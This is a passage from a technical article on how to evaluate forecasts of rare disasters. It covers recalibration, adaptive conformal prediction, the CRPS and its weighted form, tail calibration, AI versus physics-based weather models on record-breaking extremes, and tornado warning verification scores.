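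Those errors can be large. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024), the same researchers applied the correction to random forests for the Lac La Biche region. They varied the share of quiet cases and the number of inputs each tree considers when it splits the data. Neither choice should affect the total number of fires a model predicts, but the highest total was more than 40% above the lowest.

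Part of the reason is that the correction magnifies small differences between high forecasts. In a simulation with s = 0.03, it reduced the highest outputs of two forests from 98.4% and 95.2% to 65% and 37%. The simulated forests also overestimated the overall rate in almost every configuration. Single decision trees did too, by as much as 23% when events made up about 2% of cases. On the real fire data, though, a different software implementation predicted far too few fires under some settings.

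Phelps and colleagues therefore advise developers to fit the correction to data in which events occur at their natural rate. The usual method, Platt's scaling, fits a logistic curve to the model's raw outputs. Phelps and colleagues prove that this can't fix even a perfect model after undersampling, because the correct adjustment is a straight line in the log-odds of the outputs. They recommend fitting a flexible curve to the log-odds instead.

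A learned correction still depends on data from past years. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues drew attention to the loss of calibration when conditions change, and researchers are still comparing remedies. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) tests ten corrections with five training methods. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections helped when images were mildly distorted, but much less as the distortion grew, and sometimes left models worse calibrated than without correction.

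*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same weakness in models that classify satellite images. It used temperature scaling, which makes forecasts more or less extreme by dividing the model's raw scores by a single number. When that number was fitted to clear images, one model's ECE under heavy cloud was 0.403, compared with 0.400 before the correction. Averaging several models helped somewhat. Using a final layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy. These studies concern image labels, so the errors may differ in size for forecasts of rare disasters. But the explanation applies to both, because a correction fitted to data from 2016–2021 contains no information about what changed in 2023.

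### Recalibrating as outcomes arrive

Another approach is to keep updating the correction. One simple rule replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier days that had the same forecast. Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this rule lowers the Brier score by as much as relabelling the forecasts in hindsight would have, however the weather changes.

For rare events, long-run results can take a very long time to appear. Suppose a forecaster has said 2% on 50 days and no fire has followed. This has a 36% chance of happening even if 2% is right, but the rule changes the next 2% forecast to zero. If a fire then occurs, the log score is infinite. The rule also adjusts slowly to change because it gives old outcomes as much weight as new ones. If the true chance on days with this forecast is 1% for 1,000 days and then jumps to 3%, the rule will produce a forecast of about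 1.7% after another 500 days. A moving window reacts faster but contains fewer fires, which is the same trade-off as for a trailing baseline.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range that should contain the outcome a chosen share of the time. If 99% of a model's past errors in river level were below 40 cm, the 99% range is the forecast plus or minus 40 cm. This works if future cases are exchangeable with past ones. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) removed that condition by adjusting the range after every outcome.

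Let α be the target miss rate, such as 1%, and α_t the miss rate that the method aims for at time t. Let err_t be 1 if the outcome falls outside the range and 0 if it falls inside. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is a small step size, 0.005 in their experiments. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next range, and a success raises it slightly.

The guarantee has a short proof. If α_t falls below zero, the range covers every possible value, so the next outcome can't be a miss and α_t rises again. If α_t goes above one, the range is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss and α_t falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change is γ times the sum of all the (α − err_t), so that sum stays bounded too. After T steps, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

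(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks with a target miss rate of 10%, and it performed well on all of them. A version that didn't adapt failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. However, they measured coverage over about two years of trading at a time, and a 10% miss rate allows about 50 misses in that period, so a good result could still include many misses in the worst weeks.

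The guarantee provides little assurance about the next disaster, for several reasons. With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, the bound is about 199/T, so guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes nearly 20,000 daily forecasts, or 54 years. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all days, and the misses may all fall on the worst days. For a yes-or-no event, such as a fire that occurs on 2% of days, a forecaster who always predicts "no fire" is right 98% of the time but misses every fire. Finally, the method widens its range only after a miss, which is too late if the disaster is what it missed.

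The method can also reach its average by issuing forecasts that contain no information. With the same settings, three misses in quick succession push α_t below zero. The range then includes every possible river level, so each day counts as a success until α_t returns to zero about 97 days later.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that some of this instability is unavoidable. In 10,000 independent cases, even a perfect 99% range would miss about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 10 due to chance. A method that must keep the total closer to 100 than this has to offset chance misses by widening ranges that were already right. Gui and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of performance depends on how fast the permitted gap between the average miss rate and its target shrinks. If the gap shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can meet the requirement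 and still do about as well as ordinary conformal prediction when nothing is changing. The gap in Gibbs and Candès's guarantee shrinks as 1/T, which is too fast to avoid the loss.

Newer methods are designed to respond faster to change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives coverage bounds for shorter periods without needing to know the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises how the method uses past errors, but its guarantee is still for the long-run average.

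### Calibration without knowledge

An evaluator who knows that a forecaster recalibrates continually should give it little credit for being calibrated, because being calibrated takes no knowledge of the subject. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* by treating forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster can't randomize, Nature can make every forecast badly wrong, for example by causing a fire whenever the forecast is below 50% and preventing one otherwise. But if the forecaster can randomize, and Nature doesn't know the result of each draw in advance, the forecaster can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies in the long run.

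A later, simpler version of the idea, which Foster and Hart call forecast hedging, shows how this can work. Suppose fires have followed 3% of a forecaster's 2% forecasts but only 1% of its 3% forecasts. It now picks one of those two forecasts at random. If a fire breaks out, its calibration improves if it said 3% and worsens if it said 2%. If there is no fire, the reverse is true. With the right odds of picking each forecast, the expected gains and losses nearly cancel whether or not there is a fire. The forecaster needs its past record to set those odds, but it doesn't need any information about the weather.

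A forecaster that knows nothing about the events it predicts can guarantee calibration only over a long record. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that in general the best guaranteed calibration error for such methods shrinks only as 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. Ignoring constants, that is about 1.7 percentage points after ten years of daily forecasts, nearly as large as a 2% risk, so the guarantee is not useful for rare events over a realistic record. Such a forecaster can still often look calibrated by repeating the recent base rate. An evaluator can therefore credit a calibrated forecaster with knowing which days are dangerous only if it also beats the recent base rate on a proper score.

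## Scoring severity and testing on record-breaking events

If the threshold for a large fire is 500 acres, a yes-or-no forecast treats fires of 501 and 500,000 acres as the same event. Anyone deciding how many crews to hire or how high to build a flood wall also needs to know how severe the event could be. A forecaster can give a probability for every possible size, temperature or water level. The evaluator then has to score this distribution against the single value that occurred.

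### The continuous ranked probability score

Meteorologists usually do this with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and let y be what actually happened. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where 1[y ≤ z] equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. At each level z, the squared term is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome will exceed z. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all levels, so lower is better.

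Suppose a forecaster thinks a river is equally likely to peak at 2, 3 or 6 metres tomorrow, and it peaks at 5 metres.

| Levels | Forecast chance of staying at or below | Did it? | Squared error | Squared error × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 m | 1/3 | no | 1/9 | 0.11 m |
| 3 to 5 m | 2/3 | no | 4/9 | 0.89 m |
| 5 to 6 m | 2/3 | yes | 1/9 | 0.11 m |

The total is 1.11 metres. The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single level. A single forecast of 3 metres would therefore have scored 2 metres.

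If G is the true distribution, forecasting F instead of G raises the expected CRPS by ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz. This is the excess Brier score, (f − q)², integrated over all levels z. It is smallest when F = G, so the CRPS is proper.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Ordinary days dominate an average CRPS because there are so many of them. Evaluators who care about disasters could exclude those days, but scoring only the days when a disaster happened rewards forecasters who always predict one. Forecasters who honestly report the risk can then score worse than those who exaggerate it, a problem that Lerch and colleagues (2017) called the forecaster's dilemma.

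Suppose a river peaks at 2 metres on 990 days out of 1,000 and floods to 6 metres on the other 10. All 10 floods come on the 100 days when a storm is near, and nobody can tell in advance which of those days will flood.

| Forecaster | Average CRPS on the 10 flood days | Average CRPS on all 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Careful: 10% chance of 6 m on storm days, otherwise 2 m | 3.24 m | 0.036 m |
| Complacent: 2 m every day | 4.00 m | 0.040 m |
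| Alarmist: 6 m every day | 0 m | 3.96 m |

On the flood days alone, the alarmist looks perfect, even though 99% of their forecasts are 4 metres too high. The careful forecaster, who used all the available information, looks almost as bad as the complacent one.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a flood is q and states f. If only floods are scored, the expected loss is q × 4(1 − f)². This is smallest at f = 1 for every q above zero, so the score isn't proper, even though the CRPS itself is.

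Selecting days by their outcome also makes good single-value forecasts look biased toward normal conditions. Suppose temperatures are normally distributed and a forecaster always gives the best possible estimate, which accounts for 90% of the variance. On days that turn out 10°C above normal, the forecasts will average only 9°C above normal, because unpredictable variation contributed to the heat on some of those days. The average shortfall grows in proportion to the event's severity, reaching 1.4°C on days 14°C above normal.

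### Weighting levels instead of choosing days

The remedy is to score every day but count only the levels that matter. In 2011 Gneiting and Ranjan proposed the threshold-weighted CRPS, which puts a weight w(z) inside the integral:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz.

Most often, w is 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy way to compute this version, which is to raise every value below t to t in both the forecast and the outcome, then take the ordinary CRPS. With a threshold of 4 metres, the first river forecast becomes 4, 4 and 6 metres, and its score is 0.56.

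In the thousand-day example with a threshold of 5 metres, the careful forecaster scores 0.009 metres, the complacent one 0.010 and the alarmist 0.99. The alarmist now does much worse than the others because the score also includes quiet days, when any probability the forecaster put above 5 metres adds a penalty.

A fourth forecaster might give the same flood chances as the careful one but put the ordinary level at 2.2 metres instead of 2. This forecaster scores 0.232 on the plain CRPS, about six times as bad as the complacent one. It scores 0.009 on the threshold-weighted score, the same as the careful one, because the error affects only levels well below a flood.

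This version of the score is proper but not strictly proper, because the probabilities a forecaster gives for levels below t don't affect it. It makes sense to publish the plain CRPS as well. The evaluator can use different thresholds for different places and seasons, but has to set them all before seeing the outcomes.

### Large errors in the tail

Even a weighted score may barely change when a forecast is wrong about the far tail, the part of the distribution that holds the most extreme values. Suppose daily rain at a wet place averages 1 cm, and the true chance of more than z cm is e^(−z). A forecaster mixes 99% of this distribution with 1% of another that has the same average but a much heavier tail, in which the chance of more than z cm is 1/(1 + z)². The forecast then implies that a day with over 15 cm of rain comes about once in 70 years, when the true rate is about once in 9,000 years.

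The forecaster's expected CRPS is only 0.0005% worse than that of the true distribution. If the evaluator counts only levels above 10 cm, the difference is still just 0.055%. The difference is small because the excess score depends on the square of the error in probability, and these probabilities are all tiny.

Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that this problem affects every proper score. A forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best one. Choosing a different weight doesn't help, so a good average score can't establish that a forecaster has the tail right.

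Allen and colleagues proposed a direct check in 2024, which they call tail calibration. It asks two things about outcomes above a high threshold t:

- Occurrence: did the outcome exceed t about as often as the forecast probabilities implied?
- Severity: when it did, were the amounts by which it exceeded t as large as forecast?

For the second check, the evaluator finds where each outcome above t falls within the forecast for such outcomes:

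u = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

If the forecasts are right, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Formally, tail calibration requires both checks to hold in the limit as t rises.

In the rain example, suppose the evaluator has ten years of data from 1,000 such places and treats all the days as independent. With a threshold of 10 cm, the forecasts imply 466 exceedances, but only about 166 occur. The forecaster also expects half of the exceedances to top 12.1 cm, but only about 12% do. Both errors are easy to see here, although they barely affect the CRPS.

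The two checks should be used together because the severity check uses only extreme outcomes. A forecaster could do well on it while predicting far too many extremes, which the occurrence check would expose. As with any calibration test, a forecaster can also be tail calibrated without knowing which days are dangerous. Evaluators also cannot observe the limit, because there are no data beyond the highest value in the record.

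### Burnt area in Portugal

A wildfire study shows that the measured benefit of modelling the tail better can be small. In *XGBoost meets INLA*, Hu, Bispo and colleagues (2026) forecast the number of fires and the burnt area a month ahead for 278 Portuguese councils. A machine-learning model first makes a single estimate from weather, vegetation and past fires, and a statistical model then turns it into a full distribution. They trained on data from 2011–2022 and tested on data from 2023.

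Three models use machine-learning estimates but differ in the distribution they use for burnt area: a light-tailed gamma, a Weibull, or an extended generalised Pareto, which allows very large fires. A fourth model keeps the Pareto shape but replaces the machine-learning estimates with the previous month's temperature and fire weather index.

| Model | CRPS | Burnt-area score, unweighted | Burnt-area score, weighted |
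|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 4.75 | 565 | 14.2 |
| Weibull | 4.78 | 577 | 14.6 |
| Gamma | 4.83 | 578 | 14.5 |
| Pareto, without machine learning | 4.89 | 594 | 14.7 |

The last two columns show a stepwise version of the threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up squared errors in the forecast probabilities at 16 thresholds from 0 to 50,000 hectares. In the weighted column, an error at 50,000 hectares counts about four times as much as the same error at 1,000 hectares and 26 times as much as one at 100. The CRPS column instead uses the square root of the burnt area, which shrinks the differences between large fires. On that scale, the gap between 10,000 and 12,100 hectares equals the gap between 0 and 100.

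The heavy-tailed model is best on every score, but only about 2% better than the gamma. Hu and colleagues explain that the model already shifts the whole distribution upwards when its inputs indicate a bad month, so the shape of the tail matters little. The results of Brehmer and Strokorb suggest a second reason for the small gap, which is that average scores would probably have been close even if one tail had been badly wrong. Few councils lose 50,000 hectares in a month, so errors at that threshold add little to the average even with the largest weight.

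A check much like the occurrence test is more informative. For each threshold, the share of council-months above it in 2023 fell between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the model's simulations. The model passes this check, but its forecasts may have been slightly low, since the observed share was always above the simulated median. The model also reproduced October 2017, when more than 250,000 hectares burned, but that month was in the training data. One test year gives little evidence about how the model would forecast another month like October 2017.

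### Record heat, cold and wind

Some tests use events more extreme than anything in a model's training data. The largest is *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the study described in the first section. It compares the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast.

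The records come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also served as the models' training data. Zhang and colleagues found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in each of 244,450 land cells about 28 km across. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A record for March may be an ordinary temperature in July, so many of these events were unusual for the season but still within the range of the training data.

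HRES's lead on the record cases was largest at short forecast ranges. It also led in 2018, when the El Niño cycle was in a different phase. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the event broke the record, as if something loosely capped each model's forecasts near the old extreme. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and it underestimated extreme heat and wind only slightly.

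Some details of the test favoured the AI models. The GraphCast version used for 2020 had also been trained on 2018 and 2019, so its training data may have included some values beyond the 1979–2017 limits. GraphCast's operational version had been fine-tuned on data from 2016–2021, which include the test year, but it still performed worse than HRES.

Choosing cases because they turned out to be records does invite the forecaster's dilemma. A model that exaggerated every hot day would have done well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and did several things about it:

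- They reported errors over all days, where no model showed signs of artificial exaggeration.
- They counted false alarms as well as misses. To allow for a model that is uniformly too low, they raised or lowered all its forecasts by the same multiple of their local standard deviation. At any given share of records caught, a larger share of HRES's alarms were correct.
- They selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using those where both HRES and operational GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate.

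The last test avoids the dilemma completely, but it leaves out the records that GraphCast failed to predict, and it has far fewer cases.

The straight-line growth of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks. Deterministic AI models learn to predict an average outcome, and the temperature example above shows that even a perfect forecaster of averages would fall short by more on more extreme days. But this effect should be smallest at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain. The gap between HRES and the AI models was largest at those lead times, so the AI models probably have a real difficulty with records.

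### A different ranking from the same forecasts

Biegert and colleagues object to selecting cases by outcome, and their own comparison reached nearly the opposite result. They scored the same four models' forecasts for all days in 2020 with a threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, and the ranking barely changed when the threshold rose to record levels.

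The CRPS of a single-value forecast is its absolute error, so they first turned each forecast into a distribution. They used the isotonic regression behind CORP, extended to whole distributions. For each place, variable and lead time, it finds the distributions that best fit the year's outcomes, while requiring that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution. This treats all models alike, whatever error they were trained to minimise.

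The method also corrects the forecasts in hindsight. If a model forecasts 38°C whenever the temperature reaches 42°C, the method converts its 38 to 42 and doesn't penalize the underestimate. Someone using the model before the record fell couldn't have made this correction, because no earlier day would have shown that a forecast of 38°C meant 42°C. The result therefore measures how well the models rank the days, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the errors in the forecasts a user would actually see.

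This accounts for much of the disagreement but perhaps not all, because HRES also did better in the test that allowed for uniform underestimates. The studies also used different grids. Biegert and colleagues used cells about 170 km across, which smooth out local peaks. An emergency planner who reads the raw forecast should give more weight to the results for record-breaking events. A forecasting office that corrects its models has more reason to use the other ranking, but it needs to test its corrections on later record-breaking events.

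### Withholding the strongest events

A researcher can control which events are unprecedented for a model by removing them from the training data. In an early experiment of this kind, Scher and Messori (2019) trained a neural network on the Lorenz system, three simple equations that behave chaotically. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but did very poorly on any part they had removed.

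In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) used real weather data to test whether an AI model can forecast storms stronger than any it was trained on. A "gray swan" is an event that is possible but so rare that it is missing from the training data. They trained several versions of the weather model FourCastNet, including one on all the data and another without any Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, and tested them on Category 5 storms. The versions were about equally accurate on global weather overall, but the one trained without the stronger storms couldn't forecast the Category 5 storms accurately.

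This is better evidence about the cause than a comparison of different models, because the versions differ only in what they have seen.

Other versions were trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin, and they could forecast Category 5 storms there with some skill. Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers, said in Smart Cities Dive's *Can AI accurately predict weather?* (2026) that the team hadn't expected the models to learn from other regions. The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* summarised the research as finding that neural networks can't forecast events beyond their training data, which is true only if "beyond" means unlike anything in the data from any region.

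A real storm in Dubai in April 2024 has since supported the idea. It brought about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. The researchers who studied these forecasts attribute the success to similar storms elsewhere in the training data, and call this "translocation". In October 2026 the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* presented learning from other regions as a way for AI to forecast such events.

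Evaluators should therefore separate events with no precedent in one place from events with no precedent anywhere. An AI model may handle a desert's first flood if it has seen floods in another desert. A heatwave hotter than any on record in any comparable climate is a harder test. But applying what a model learned in one region to another, known as translocation, isn't reliable even for local records. Many of the records that GraphCast underestimated in 2020 probably had close counterparts elsewhere.

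Simulated climates allow a similar test of how often extremes occur. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) trained an AI model on 100 years from a simple physics-based climate model, then ran both models for 50,000 summers. The AI model gave wrong return periods for heatwaves, even those that occur about once a decade. In France, its estimate was right for a heatwave expected once in 2,000 years, but only because its return-period curve happened to cross the physics-based model's curve at that point. An evaluator who checked only that return period would have missed the model's errors at other return periods.

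Lancelin and colleagues used the same AI model's forecasts to pick out the runs of the physics-based model that looked likely to become heatwaves, and made more copies of those runs. With only 400 runs at a time, they accurately estimated return periods of up to 50,000 years. The AI model ranked the runs well enough for this even though its own heatwave frequencies were wrong, much like Forecaster B in the first section.

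Longer runs of other AI models gave similar results. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) ran three of them, including Microsoft's Aurora, freely for four years and counted hot and cold extremes in several regions. Extremes were too rare in 21 of 30 combinations of model and region. Four years is a short sample for the rarest events, but the thresholds started at fairly common events, such as the hottest fifth of the data.

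### Hurricane track and intensity

Each hurricane season is a live test of AI models. Forecasters score predictions of a storm's track (the path of its centre, with errors in nautical miles) separately from predictions of its intensity (its wind speed, with errors in knots). AI models have done much better on track than on intensity.

In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) gives hurricane forecasting results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The results come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC). Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than every other publicly available model and NHC's official forecasts. Its track error five days ahead was as much as 30% smaller than NHC's. It also beat NHC at most forecast ranges in 2025.

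DeepMind's model was only about as accurate as NHC at forecasting intensity in 2026. HCCA, which combines the best models and corrects their biases as the season goes on, was the most accurate. DeepMind's model still compared well with specialised physics-based hurricane models, which need far more computing power.

In 2025, ECMWF's AI model forecast storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its intensity forecasts were worse than simple climatology. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applies only to the single forecast, so the AI ensemble may still forecast storms that are too weak. It is also unclear how well the correction would work for a storm stronger than those used to design it.

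AI models forecast a hurricane's path better than its strength because the path depends on large-scale winds, which the models forecast well. Strength depends on a small core, which ERA5's grid blurs. Because of this blurring, evaluators also need to choose their reference data carefully. Messori and colleagues note that conclusions about intensity can reverse depending on whether the evaluator uses ERA5 or "best-track" data, which are meteorologists' final estimates for each storm.

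Average error also doesn't measure how consistent forecasts are from run to run. For Hurricane Lowell in 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were the most accurate, but at first they shifted much more than NHC's. NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency because sudden changes make evacuations harder to plan.

### Leading on average and falling short on records

The heat records of 2020 were only about 0.09% of the cases that Zhang and colleagues could have scored, so they hardly affect an average over the year. Suppose one model has an average squared error of 1.0 on ordinary cases and 25 on records, while another has 1.2 and 4. The first model's average squared error over all cases is 15% lower than the second's, even though its error on records is more than six times as large.

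Training minimises the same average error, and getting records right does little to reduce it. Models that minimise squared error also smooth their forecasts when the outcome is uncertain, which lowers the average error but weakens peaks. Physics-based models have other faults, but their equations still apply when the temperature passes the old record.

The result is often a forecast with the right place and time but the wrong strength. Messori and colleagues cite the July 2021 rain in Henan, which broke China's hourly rainfall record. A few days ahead, GraphCast predicted the rain's location and timing better than HRES did, but it underestimated the total, even in forecasts that started as the rain began. Evaluators can distinguish these errors by scoring location, timing and peak value separately.

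Most of this evidence comes from older models. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 papers, found in a literature search dated 30 October 2026, that compare AI with physics-based forecasts of extremes. AI models were often better for ordinary temperature extremes and cyclone tracks. Only a few of the papers covered record-breaking events, and in those, physics-based models generally did better. Almost all of those tests used AI models that give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error.

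Newer AI models produce ensembles and don't smooth in the same way. Google's GenCast had higher Brier skill than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for extreme heat, cold and wind. Another AI ensemble, GenEPS, gave better probabilities for the exceptional June 2023 heatwave in northern China, although the averages of both ensembles were too low in the northeast. These results are encouraging, but developers often ran the tests themselves, and none systematically covered records. Zhang and colleagues expect the problem to persist because ensembles learn from the same historical data, which is a reasonable argument but has not been tested systematically.

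The gap on record-breaking events is well established for the models of 2022 and 2023 but unresolved for the newest ones, including WeatherNext 3. DeepMind's competitive intensity forecasts in 2026 suggest that AI models don't have to underestimate peak intensity. But those results are averaged over a season, and a model could match the National Hurricane Center (NHC) on typical storms while underestimating one stronger than any before.

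A test of the newest models would have to define records separately for each model's training period. The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave is in the training data of a model trained up to 2024, so it is not unprecedented for that model. For such comparisons, Messori and colleagues recommend starting all models from the same initial conditions and checking them against independent observations, such as weather station data. The evaluator can then score every day with the threshold-weighted CRPS, using the old record as the threshold, and report how far each model's forecasts fell short when the record broke.

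## Judging warnings by misses, false alarms and costs

Many forecast users must make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to evacuate a town. A probability becomes a warning when someone sets a cut-off and acts on every forecast above it. Each case is then a hit (a warning followed by the event), a false alarm (a warning without the event), a miss (an event without a warning) or a correct negative (neither). Evaluators count these four outcomes in a two-by-two table.

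The table discards information, because forecasts of 6% and 60% count as the same warning if the cut-off is 5%. *Ensemble verification and extreme events* (Ferro, 2017) recommends proper scores for ranking probability forecasts, so it makes sense to use the table only for judging the warnings.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools these results in one table.

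| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured success by the percentage of correct forecasts, which was 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that never forecasting a tornado would have scored 98.2%. Finley could even have raised his percentage by throwing away information. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, imagines him tossing a coin after each tornado forecast and changing the forecast to "no tornado" on tails. He would have correctly forecast only about 14 tornadoes instead of 28, but about 97.4% of all his forecasts would have been correct.

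Gilbert proposed two other measures. One divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, which gives 28/123, or 0.228. Meteorologists now call it the threat score. It ignores the easy correct negatives, but it still gives credit for lucky guesses. If Finley had issued his 100 warnings at random, he could have expected 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Gilbert's second measure subtracts these from both parts of the fraction:

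(28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216.

This is the equitable threat score that Hamill and Juras used for rain.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a share i of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random makes the rest. If the guesser says "tornado" with probability j, the share of tornadoes with a warning is H = i + (1 − i)j, and the share of tornado-free cases with a warning is F = (1 − i)j. Subtracting F from H leaves i, which is Peirce's score. For Finley, H is 28/51 and F is 72/2,752, so the score is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

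Ebert and Milne (2022) argue in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* that the Peirce skill score is the only one in the literature adequate for rare and severe events. They object to the threat score and F1 because the score that guessing would earn varies from one test to the next. The same score can therefore be better than chance in one test and worse than chance in another.

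Peirce's score gives very little weight to the share of warnings that come true, a weakness the mathematician M. H. Doolittle noticed at the time. In Finley's table, one more hit raises the score by 1/51 and one more false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so a hit makes up for 54 false alarms. A warning therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of a tornado exceeds the base rate of 1.8%, however much the warning costs.

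### What a changing base rate does to each measure

Suppose tornadoes become twice as common, but Finley still warns of the same share of them and gives false alarms in the same share of cases without a tornado. In the table, a, b, c and d are the numbers of hits, false alarms, misses and correct negatives, n is their total, and r is the number of hits expected by chance.

| Measure | Formula | Finley | Twice as many tornadoes |
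|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | (a + d)/n | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| False alarm ratio | b/(a + b) | 72% | 56% |
| Frequency bias | (a + b)/(a + c) | 1.96 | 1.24 |
| Threat score | a/(a + b + c) | 0.228 | 0.324 |
| Equitable threat score | (a − r)/(a + b + c − r) | 0.216 | 0.306 |
| Hit rate, H | a/(a + c) | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| False alarm rate, F | b/(b + d) | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Peirce's score | H − F | 0.523 | 0.523 |
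| Odds ratio | ad/(bc) | 45 | 45 |

The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate have similar names but can have very different values. Finley's false alarm ratio, the share of his warnings that were wrong, was 72%, while his false alarm rate, the share of quiet cases in which he gave a warning, was 2.6%.

The last four measures don't change because they depend only on H and F. Ferro and Stephenson, in *Extremal Dependence Indices* (2011), call such measures base-rate independent and recommend them for monitoring a forecaster over time. They compare the hit rate to the sensitivity of a medical test, which stays the same however many people have the disease.

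This works for a base-rate shift, but other changes can alter the measures. In the hypothetical district from the first section, suppose officials warn on every severe day. Peirce's score is 0.43 at first and about 0.42 after the base-rate shift. It falls to 0.17 when the relation between conditions and fires changes. When severe days become more common, it rises to 0.52, even though the forecaster hasn't improved. Ferro and Stephenson acknowledge that skill can change with the base rate, for example between summer and winter. An evaluator who sees Peirce's score rise should check whether the mix of days has changed before crediting the forecaster.

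### Why scores shrink as events become rarer

Raising the threshold that defines the event creates a separate problem. Ferro and Stephenson examined 6,266 six-hour rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland and found that the hit rate and the false alarm rate both fell towards zero as they moved to heavier rain.

This happens because hits usually disappear faster than events. If the base rate is p and a guesser warns as often as events occur, the share of cases that are hits is p². Making the event ten times rarer then makes hits a hundred times rarer. Skilled forecasters lose hits more slowly, roughly in proportion to p^(2/(1+λ)), where λ is 0 for guessing and approaches 1 for the best forecasters. The extremal dependence index (EDI) estimates λ:

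EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

To see why, suppose warnings and events are equally common. The hit rate is then roughly p^((1−λ)/(1+λ)), and for very rare events F is close to p. Putting these into the formula cancels ln p and leaves λ. The next table assumes λ is two thirds, about the value an older index of this kind approached for the Scottish rain.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Threat score | Peirce's score | EDI |
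|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 25% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.01% | 16% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

Ferro and Stephenson also propose a symmetric version, SEDI, which stays the same if the evaluator swaps events and non-events:

SEDI = −ln(odds ratio) / ln[HF(1 − H)(1 − F)].

Finley scores 0.72 on EDI and 0.75 on SEDI. Both depend only on H and F, so a pure base-rate shift leaves them unchanged.

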